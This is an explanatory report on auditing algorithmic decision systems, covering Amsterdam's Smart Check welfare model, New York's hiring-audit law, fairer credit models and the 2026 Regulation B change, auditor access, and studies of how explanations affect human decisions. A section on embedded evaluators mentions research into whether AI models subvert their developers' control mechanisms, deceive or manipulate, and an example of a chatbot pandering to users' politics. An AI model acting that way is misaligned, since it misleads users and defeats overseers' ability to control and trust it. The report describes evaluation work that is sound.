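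In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the Smart Check project. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists Smart Check as out of use. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

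### Whether Smart Check should have existed

People whom Smart Check would have scored objected to it well before the pilot. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. The developers responded to its comments by using fewer features and dropping age. In March 2022, however, the council called for an end to the experiment, saying that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

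That argument would apply equally to a model with no bias. Its premise is questionable, because Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, and caseworkers were already screening every application. But the council also asked what recipients would gain, which a fairness metric doesn't measure. Council member Anke van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs and the constant demand for paperwork. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

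De Zwart also warned the city before the pilot that balancing the data by nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and that this would be hard to notice. He thought the city had used every recommended tool on a project that was a bad idea from the start. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, sees the outcome differently, because stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

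Berkers is right that the old process needs correcting too, and the city knows about that process's bias only because it built Smart Check. This supports measuring caseworkers' decisions, which requires no model, more than it supports scoring applicants. Safeguards may not persuade applicants to accept being scored. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which even a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions and did not change their basic rejection of them.

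### New York City's Local Law 144

Amsterdam measured its model by choice, but New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias. Employers and agencies must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

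The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio* for each group:

impact ratio = (share of the group selected) / (share selected in the group with the highest share)

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the ratios from the share of each group that scored above the median. The rules require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. A hypothetical hiring tool shows why the combined ratios matter.

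| Group | Applicants | Selected | Share selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

The tool selected 140 of the 300 men (46.7%) and 120 of the 300 women (40%), so the ratio for women as a whole is 0.86, which passes the American 80% rule. The ratio for Black women is 0.60, well below the 80% threshold.

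The ratio is a version of demographic parity and has the same weakness, since it doesn't account for who could do the job. The city also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Publication is meant to put pressure on employers, which can work only if they publish.

Few employers published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly, so an employer can decide that its recruiters give enough weight to other factors to make its tool exempt, and publish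 nothing. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has no tool, an exempt tool or an unlawful one. An employer with a bad ratio also has the most reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants could use it in a lawsuit.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one.

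According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so a system that relies on complaints will tend to miss the employers who hide the most. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, and they advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Stricter enforcement would help against employers the law clearly covers, but the definition would still give the others as much discretion as before.

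### Searching for a fairer loan model

American credit law long went further than New York's hiring law, because unequal results could make a lender liable. Under the old commentary on Regulation B, a neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need. Even then, the lender could lose if a method with less unequal results, which lawyers call a *less discriminatory alternative*, could reasonably have met that need equally well.

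Machine learning makes alternatives easier to find, because many different models can be almost equally accurate. A lender trains a large number of them, varying the features, the settings or the random numbers that start the training, or adding a penalty for unequal results. It discards those that predict defaults noticeably worse than its current model, then compares approval rates in the rest. Suppose a bank gets these results, where a higher AUC means better predictions:

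| Model | AUC | Majority approved | Minority approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.800 | 60% | 39% | 0.65 |
| B | 0.799 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| C | 0.797 | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| D | 0.770 | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |

If the bank will accept a loss of up to 0.005 in AUC, it can choose between B and C, and C has the smaller gap. Out of every 1,000 minority applicants, C would approve 90 more than the current model. The bank would use group membership to compare the models but not to decide any application, so the same formula and threshold would apply to everyone. This avoids the main legal problem with separate thresholds for each group.

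Lenders rarely publish the results of their searches for less discriminatory models. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had used open-source software to produce alternatives to some credit card lenders' models. The alternatives appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well as the originals. In a more public test, the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax examined the online lender Upstart's model from 2020 to 2024 under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The firm found an alternative with a smaller approval gap for Black applicants and slightly lower accuracy, but it and Upstart could not agree on how to decide whether the loss of accuracy was acceptable.

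Their disagreement shows a limit of the method, which can rank the models in the table but can't determine whether 0.797 is as good as 0.800. A small loss of accuracy may cost a large lender a lot of money, but it may also be smaller than the measurement error.

A bank can also mistake luck for improvement. With 1,000 test applicants in each group and approval rates near 50%, sampling error typically moves the measured gap by about two percentage points. If the bank tests 100 models and picks the one with the smallest gap, part of the apparent improvement will probably disappear with new applicants. Amsterdam's correction also looked successful on past cases, so a bank should check its chosen model on new ones.

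Another difficulty is that US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race outside mortgage lending, so they often have to estimate it from surnames and addresses. All the models in the search also learn from the same records, so if those records wrongly list freelancers as having no steady income, every model will learn from that mistake.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B in a rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. It had already stopped using the concept in supervision and enforcement, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes. In April 2025, President Trump had ordered agencies across the government to do the same. The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and bars for-profit lenders from using race, national origin or sex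 to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. Lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit.

The old regulation had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. The new text reads, "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A neutral criterion can still be unlawful if it stands in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people. Suppose the people who lose loans because the model gives extra points for long residence mostly belong to one ethnic group. Under the old rule, the bank might have had to defend those points as a business need, and an equally accurate model without them would have been strong evidence against it. Under the new rule, someone has to show that the bank meant to disadvantage that group. The existence of a less discriminatory alternative is weak evidence of intent, unless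 perhaps the bank knew about it and rejected it for a bad reason.

In support of the rule, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) describes the bureau's old approach as well-intentioned but going beyond the clear language of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and objects to disparate impact theories that do not demonstrate causation. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B*, the bureau also reasoned that the Supreme Court has never held that disparate impact claims are available under every anti-discrimination law. The bureau acknowledged that people had relied on the old reading, but considered following the statute more important.

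The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that is helping to sue the bureau, makes the opposite case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Regulators and courts had accepted disparate impact under the act for 50 years, and Congress amended the act several times without removing it. When Congress extended the act in 1976, committee reports endorsed the effects test from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case. NCLC adds that the act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court interpreted the same language in *Griggs*.

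Whether the credit act covers disparate impact depends largely on a test that the Supreme Court set out in *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case. Under that test, a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the state of mind behind them, and if this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which describes a consequence. The credit act has no such phrase, which helps the bureau, but the act's history favours the bureau's opponents. The courts will have to decide, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

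Two lawsuits challenge the rollback of fair lending protections. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule contradicts the statute and that the bureau did not properly analyse the costs, allowed only 32 days for comments, and did not answer them adequately. More than 60,000 people and organisations had commented. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in October.

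### What lenders still have to do

Mortgage lenders have gained the least from the change, because the Fair Housing Act covers home loans, including loans secured on a home or used to improve one. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its regulation on disparate impact, but that disparate impact claims remain possible under the Act because the Supreme Court has recognised them.

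Much of the legal protection against discrimination in credit cards, car loans and personal loans now depends on the state. In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states asserted in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that federal agencies cannot rewrite state or federal law and that unjustified disparate impact is still illegal. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen the state's fair-lending enforcement. New Jersey's rules on disparate impact took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop them. Lee (2026) reports in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* that the association's lawyers call the rules the most "expansive and aggressive" in the country.

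A nationwide lender therefore still has reasons to search for fairer models, but one that makes only car loans in a state without such a law has much less reason to do so, unless the courts reject the bureau's interpretation.

### Where the failures lay

Smart Check's low threshold was a technical failure that the developers could have fixed in an afternoon. The training data were a harder problem. Investigators had labelled more than half of the past cases "investigation worthy", but their judgement was in doubt, and reweighting the cases could not make the labels reliable. A random sample of applications, checked by investigators who did not know the applicants' nationality, would have helped more than another correction algorithm. The Participation Council's objection was political, and no change to the data or the model would have resolved it.

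New York's calculation worked, but the law let employers decide whether it covered them, and the city seldom checked. A public register of hiring tools, with a duty to report even those that an employer considers exempt, would at least let inspectors know which employers to ask. In lending, the main technical question was how much accuracy a model may lose to become fairer, and the bureau did not try to answer it. Its rule rests on a reading of the statute, which the courts or Congress could reverse even if the technology stayed the same.

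## What must an auditor see to check a system?

An *audit* is a check of a system by someone other than the team that built it. Its value depends on how much the auditor can see and who decides that. Amsterdam let journalists examine its welfare model, but most organisations show outsiders only what they choose to.

### Opposed interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Developers debugging a model all want the explanation to be right, but a bank has no incentive to reveal its model's flaws to an applicant who may challenge its decision.

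The bank normally chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the reference data for methods such as SHAP. For a common type of black-box model trained on German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. For a typical applicant, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. An examiner who read the code would struggle to argue that the bank should have used the other model. Researchers have also shown that providers can deliberately manipulate explanations.

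The examiner also has no correct explanation to compare against, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. Looking plausible is weak evidence that an explanation is sound. In one of the team's tests on breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the firm's explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by calculating fairness metrics on cases the auditor has chosen. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but European law also requires explanations to describe the principles "actually applied", so an auditor enforcing that duty has to check the explanations too. The auditor can test the claim that a steady income would have brought approval with a single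 query. To check a SHAP value of −40, the auditor would have to know the reference and repeat the calculation. Even then, the auditor could object only to an error, not to the firm's choice of a convenient reference.

### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With *black-box access*, auditors can send inputs and see outputs. With *white-box access*, they can also examine and modify the model's internals. *Outside-the-box access* covers surrounding evidence, such as documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. The table divides these further and adds explanations and presence inside the firm.

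| What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the firm says about the system's purpose, design and tests | Whether those statements are true |
| Explanations from the firm | Whether they fit the decisions the auditor has seen | Whether the firm chose them to hide something |
| Queries to the system | How it treats any case the auditor tries | Failures in cases nobody tried, and their causes |
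| Training data and logs | Where a fault may have come from, and what happened in a past case | How the model would treat new cases |
| The model's internals | Which information the model holds and, in part, how it uses it | How people act on the output |
| Presence inside the firm | Whether staff follow procedures and respond to warnings | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that for an audit to be informative, the auditor must at least be able to query the system. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself and work for any type of model. Documents can still be useful if they contain information the public doesn't see. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR read five passages that the AI company Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk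 report. It also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

Querying a system has limits that more queries don't always overcome. A finite number of queries can show that a system fails, but can't show that it never fails without further assumptions. Queries alone also don't let an auditor distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs for only those cases. In the loan example, no query would reveal that the bank codes freelancers as having "no steady income", because every query uses data that has already been coded. To discover this, an auditor would need the bank statements or the coding instructions.

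Access to a system's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' political views. The auditor could query the chatbot many times and see no pandering, but it would be stronger evidence if nobody could tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If someone could tell, that would be weaker evidence of pandering, since a network may hold information that it does not use. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for examining internal activity are imperfect.

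One recommendation is that every audit report state what access the auditors had. Otherwise, when an audit finds no problem, readers cannot tell whether the system was sound or the auditors lacked the access they needed to find one.

### Checking explanations by collecting them

Applicants who cannot query a model might pool their letters and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases this would take. In its setup, the auditor receives a random sample of people, with the decision about each person and an explanation of it. Each explanation gives a region of similar cases and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. Anchors have this form, and LIME and gradient methods can be interpreted this way.

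The auditor checks an explanation by looking at other people in the region it covers. If its rule predicts the wrong decision for too many of them, the explanation fails. The aim is to estimate the share of explanations that fail. The main obstacle is a small *locality*, λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. An auditor with n cases can expect only about n·λ of them to fall in that region. With 10,000 cases, that is about 500 if the region covers 5% of people, but about one if it covers 0.01%.

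Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that a sufficient number of cases is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

Here γ is the share of wrong predictions at which an explanation fails, ε₁ is the relative error allowed around that limit, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the final estimate. With γ and ε₁ both at 0.1, ε₂ at 0.05 and λ at 0.01, the formula gives about one million cases. If the smallest region covers a tenth as many people, it gives about ten million. There is also a proven lower limit on the number of cases, which grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer cases than this limit, for any auditor there is some model and set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time.

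Regions tend to shrink as the number of features, d, grows. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres of nearly the same size, and the model approves cases on the inner and outer spheres but refuses those on the middle one. A linear rule for a case on the outer sphere must either be wrong about at least one-sixth of the region it covers or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, which is about one person in 1.2 billion when there are 20 features.

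Real credit data may be much easier to explain than nested spheres. The rule "no steady income means refusal" covers four of the eight possible applicants in the loan model, so a few dozen letters would test it well. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be auditable for tables with few features. Their theorems do not cover SHAP, whose scores do not specify a region in which to check them.

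The result also assumes that the auditor cannot choose the cases. An auditor with query access could invent any number of applicants inside a small region, although they would have to be realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore recommend a third-party auditor with more access to the model. Even then, passing the test would not establish trust, because an explanation can match nearby decisions and still mislead.

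### Asking about the suspected harm

A regulator with more access still needs to know what to look for in a model with hundreds of features. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) treats this as a delegation problem. A lender builds a credit model, and a regulator with somewhat different aims can read only a short summary of it, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few features. The regulator decides what coefficients the summary must have, and the lender chooses the rest of the model.

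The regulator could instead allow only models simple enough to read in full. Blattner and colleagues proved that a complex model with a restricted summary serves the regulator better exactly when

error in summarising (lender's ideal − regulator's ideal) < error in summarising the regulator's ideal

Each "ideal" is the model that party would choose without constraints. The complex model is the better choice if a few features capture the disagreement between the parties better than they capture everything the regulator wants a model to do.

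The same reasoning determines which features belong in the summary. A general summary includes the features that best account for the model's scores on average, while a *targeted* summary includes those that best account for the disagreement. If the regulator is worried about ethnic disparities, the targeted summary includes the features that best predict an applicant's ethnic group.

Suppose all eight possible applicants in the loan model are equally common and the summary has room for one feature. A general summary would show that a steady income adds 40 points on average. If newcomers mostly belong to one ethnic group, a targeted summary would instead show that long residence adds 10 points on average, which is more useful to a regulator investigating discrimination.

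Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 features, using summaries of five features each. The approval gap in the table is the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants when the lender approves everyone with an estimated repayment probability of at least 85%.

| Lender's model | Approval gap | Mean squared prediction error |
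|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 percentage points | 0.0934 |
| Simple, with five features | 1.79 points | 0.1103 |
| Complex, restricted by a general summary | 0.87 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, restricted by a targeted summary | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |

With the targeted summary, the complex model was more accurate than the simple one and approved the groups at more equal rates. It still had about 10% more error than the unrestricted model. The groups' average predicted chance of repayment also still differed by about four percentage points, down from ten without the restriction, so a different approval threshold might have produced a larger gap in approvals.

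The loan model shows how a lender could satisfy such a restriction without changing any decision. Suppose the regulator orders the bank to reduce the average effect of residence from 10 points to 0. The bank could subtract 10 points from everyone with a long residence and then add 5 to all scores to keep the average score the same. An applicant with a steady income and high debt would then score 65 with a long residence and 55 without it. The threshold is 60, so the bank would still approve this applicant only with a long residence. The average effect would be 0 because residence would now lower the scores of people without a steady income, who are refused anyway. A regulator would therefore need to check approval rates as well as the average effect.

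The theory assumes that the lender cares only about accurate prediction, the regulator knows how applicants' features and repayment are distributed, and the summary is honest. If the lender and regulator disagree widely, or a few features cannot capture their disagreement, a simple model may be better. If they differ only over which population matters most, a fully flexible model serves both. Targeting may also add little. In a second test, where the regulator cared about accuracy in a recession, the prediction error in that scenario was 0.1555 with the targeted summary and 0.1564 with the general one.

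This proposal avoids the main problem that Bordt and colleagues identified, because the regulator picks which summary to use. But to calculate the summary independently, the regulator needs the model's scores for a large set of applicants, and data on their ethnicity to decide which features to include.

### Legal powers and missing records

The European Union's AI Act gives such access to *market surveillance authorities*, the national bodies that enforce it. Under Article 74, they can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, including by remote connection. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the act's requirements and if checking the data and documentation has proved insufficient. While the act was being drafted, Google lobbied for auditors to rely on inputs and outputs, claiming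 there would always be better methods than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

These powers are less useful until the postponed rules for Annex III systems start to apply in December 2027. Only the authorities hold the powers, so a rejected applicant or an advocacy group cannot use them.

A deployer that must explain a score it bought from a supplier may lack evidence too. Piernot notes that business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing applied to the result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host. If a bank's supplier changed its model in June, the bank might be unable to reconstruct how it reached a refusal in May, even with the applicant's data and the old score on file. No explanation method can recover the missing details afterwards,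 so the bank would have to require version records in its contract with the supplier.

### Spain's BOSCO ruling

A court can sometimes give outsiders access that a regulator has not. The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to check whether people qualify for the electricity discount for vulnerable consumers. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for public transparency, asked the government for the source code. In *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), Civio objects to the government's use of intellectual property as a reason to refuse.

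On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the state to provide the code (Tribunal Supremo, 2025, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*). The judges treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public authorities. The law allows exceptions, but applying them requires weighing the competing interests. Wisner Glusko sees the ruling as consolidating algorithmic transparency in Spain (*El impacto del Caso Bosco*, 2025).

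The ruling concerned a public body and the law on public information, so it would not entitle anyone to a private bank's code. Source code is also especially informative for a program like BOSCO, which checks whether applicants meet set requirements. With a learned model, the code may show how the developers trained it but not what it learned, so an auditor would also need the trained model, or the data and settings to reproduce it.

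### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies have reasons besides avoiding blame to limit access. A competitor could copy a leaked model, and criminals could misuse a powerful one. Training data may contain other people's bank records or medical histories. Even partial access can be risky, because some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct a model's parameters.

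Casper and colleagues argue that companies can reduce these risks without keeping auditors out. Auditors could test the model's internals through a remote connection that prevents anyone from copying the model. Alternatively, the company could give auditors a mock model and mock data to develop their tests on, then run those tests on the real model and data, much as Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests. This protects privacy, but the auditors have to trust the company to run the tests properly.

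Auditors can do the most sensitive work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely see confidential records under rules on secrecy and conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that under similar rules, AI auditors need not pose a greater risk of leaks than a company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

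Trade secrecy is a better argument against publication than against confidential inspection, which the Court of Justice chose in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A targeted summary would reveal even less, since a competitor cannot copy a model with 518 features from five coefficients.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026, developers of the most advanced AI models began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These *embedded evaluators* mainly study whether models might escape their developers' control, but they face the same questions about access as someone auditing whether a bank treats applicants fairly. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing a nearly finished model is not enough. Some risks arise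 earlier, when a company uses the model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use.

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic announced in October that it had given such access to six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

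OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine training, testing and internal use, but within an agreed scope. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

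NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them.

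Voluntary access is also a weakness, because the companies help decide who evaluates their systems, what evaluators see and how long they have access. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may hesitate to press an unwelcome finding. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure. Meanwhile, OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so Apollo can at least tell readers if it was not shown something important.

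## Do explanations help the people who read them?

An auditor can confirm that an explanation is true of a model without learning whether anyone understands it, and developers often don't know either. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey which found that researchers had tested only about a fifth of explanation methods on users.

An explanation can help its readers in at least four ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

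| Outcome | How to measure it in a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Ask whether the officer understands and trusts the model |
| Predicting the model | Show new applications and ask what score the model will give |
| Catching its errors | Include cases that the model gets wrong and count how many the officer corrects |
| Deciding better | Compare the officer's final decisions with what borrowers went on to do |

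### Reading a model and missing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) looked at all four outcomes in experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments. About a fifth worked without a model. The others saw predictions from a simple linear model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. These participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. For nearly every apartment, the predictions were the same in all four versions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

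People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. However, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than the participants on typical apartments. People who saw the two-feature model's weights also reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When the team repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices, they found the other results again, but the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

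The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The most surprising result was that participants who could see the weights, including the $350,000, stayed closer to this inflated price than those who saw a black box. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants without a model made better estimates than those with one.

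Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team suspected that readers busy with the model's weights overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. This weakens one argument for interpretable models. Doctors can study a set of readable rules for allocating kidneys and find a bad one, but someone who applies the rules case by case may not notice when they go wrong. The participants were laypeople, paid a flat $1.50 or $2.50 in the first three experiments, so a loan officer who has used one scorecard for years might do better.

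### How much explanations improve decisions

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a broader picture. They measure effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average performance with help − average performance without it) / standard deviation

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared people who had explanations with people who had only the AI's advice, in tasks where they chose between set options.

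| Comparison | Source | g |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 |
| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 |
| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 |
| AI advice with explanations against no help | Haag | 0.52 |
| AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | Haag | 0.09 |

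AI advice helped people perform better, but on average people with AI advice did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Most of the improvement came from the advice itself, and adding explanations had a standardized effect (g) of only 0.09. If performance follows a bell curve, this means that a random person with explanations would outperform a random person with only the advice about 53 times in 100. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02 and feature scores 0.11, but the difference between types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

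In 2024, Vaccaro's team found that explanations made no significant difference. In a 2026 update, the team found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it also gave an explanation, but that comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. The update also left out simple predictive models, so it has little bearing on credit scores, and Haag's estimate is the better guide for a bank.

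The 2024 analysis suggests why people so often make a good model's results worse. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision and had to judge when to trust the AI. In one study, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In a bird classification task with the same design and an AI that was also 73% accurate, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Across all the experiments, people with the AI did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Lenders usually adopt a model because they expect it to predict better than their staff, so most loan officers fall into the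 second case.

### Better decisions with fewer errors caught

Explanations can also improve decisions on average while making people less likely to catch the AI's errors. Suppose an AI gives the right advice on 80 of 100 loan applications, and an officer follows 70% of its advice, whether right or wrong. The officer makes 56 correct decisions by following good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice, or 62 in total. If explanations persuade the officer to follow 90% of the advice, the total rises to 72 + 2 = 74. But the officer now catches only 2 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 6, and the other 18 go through despite the human review.

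Explanations don't always help the people who read them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on tutoring, describes the earlier research as mixed. In one study it cites, causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable. But when the AI's decision was right and its explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the decision. Practice may not help much either. Researchers writing in *The Parliament Magazine* describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after being told how the algorithm worked and using it for several rounds.

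### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

European law relies partly on human review to keep AI from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether such review works with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

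About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" AI that took both into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The team used LIME to produce explanations for both AIs. These graded each of an applicant's characteristics, so a professional might see two pluses next to "male" and two minuses next to "female". The team also told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

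The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often did not follow the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They still followed it often enough to reverse the direction of their gender bias.

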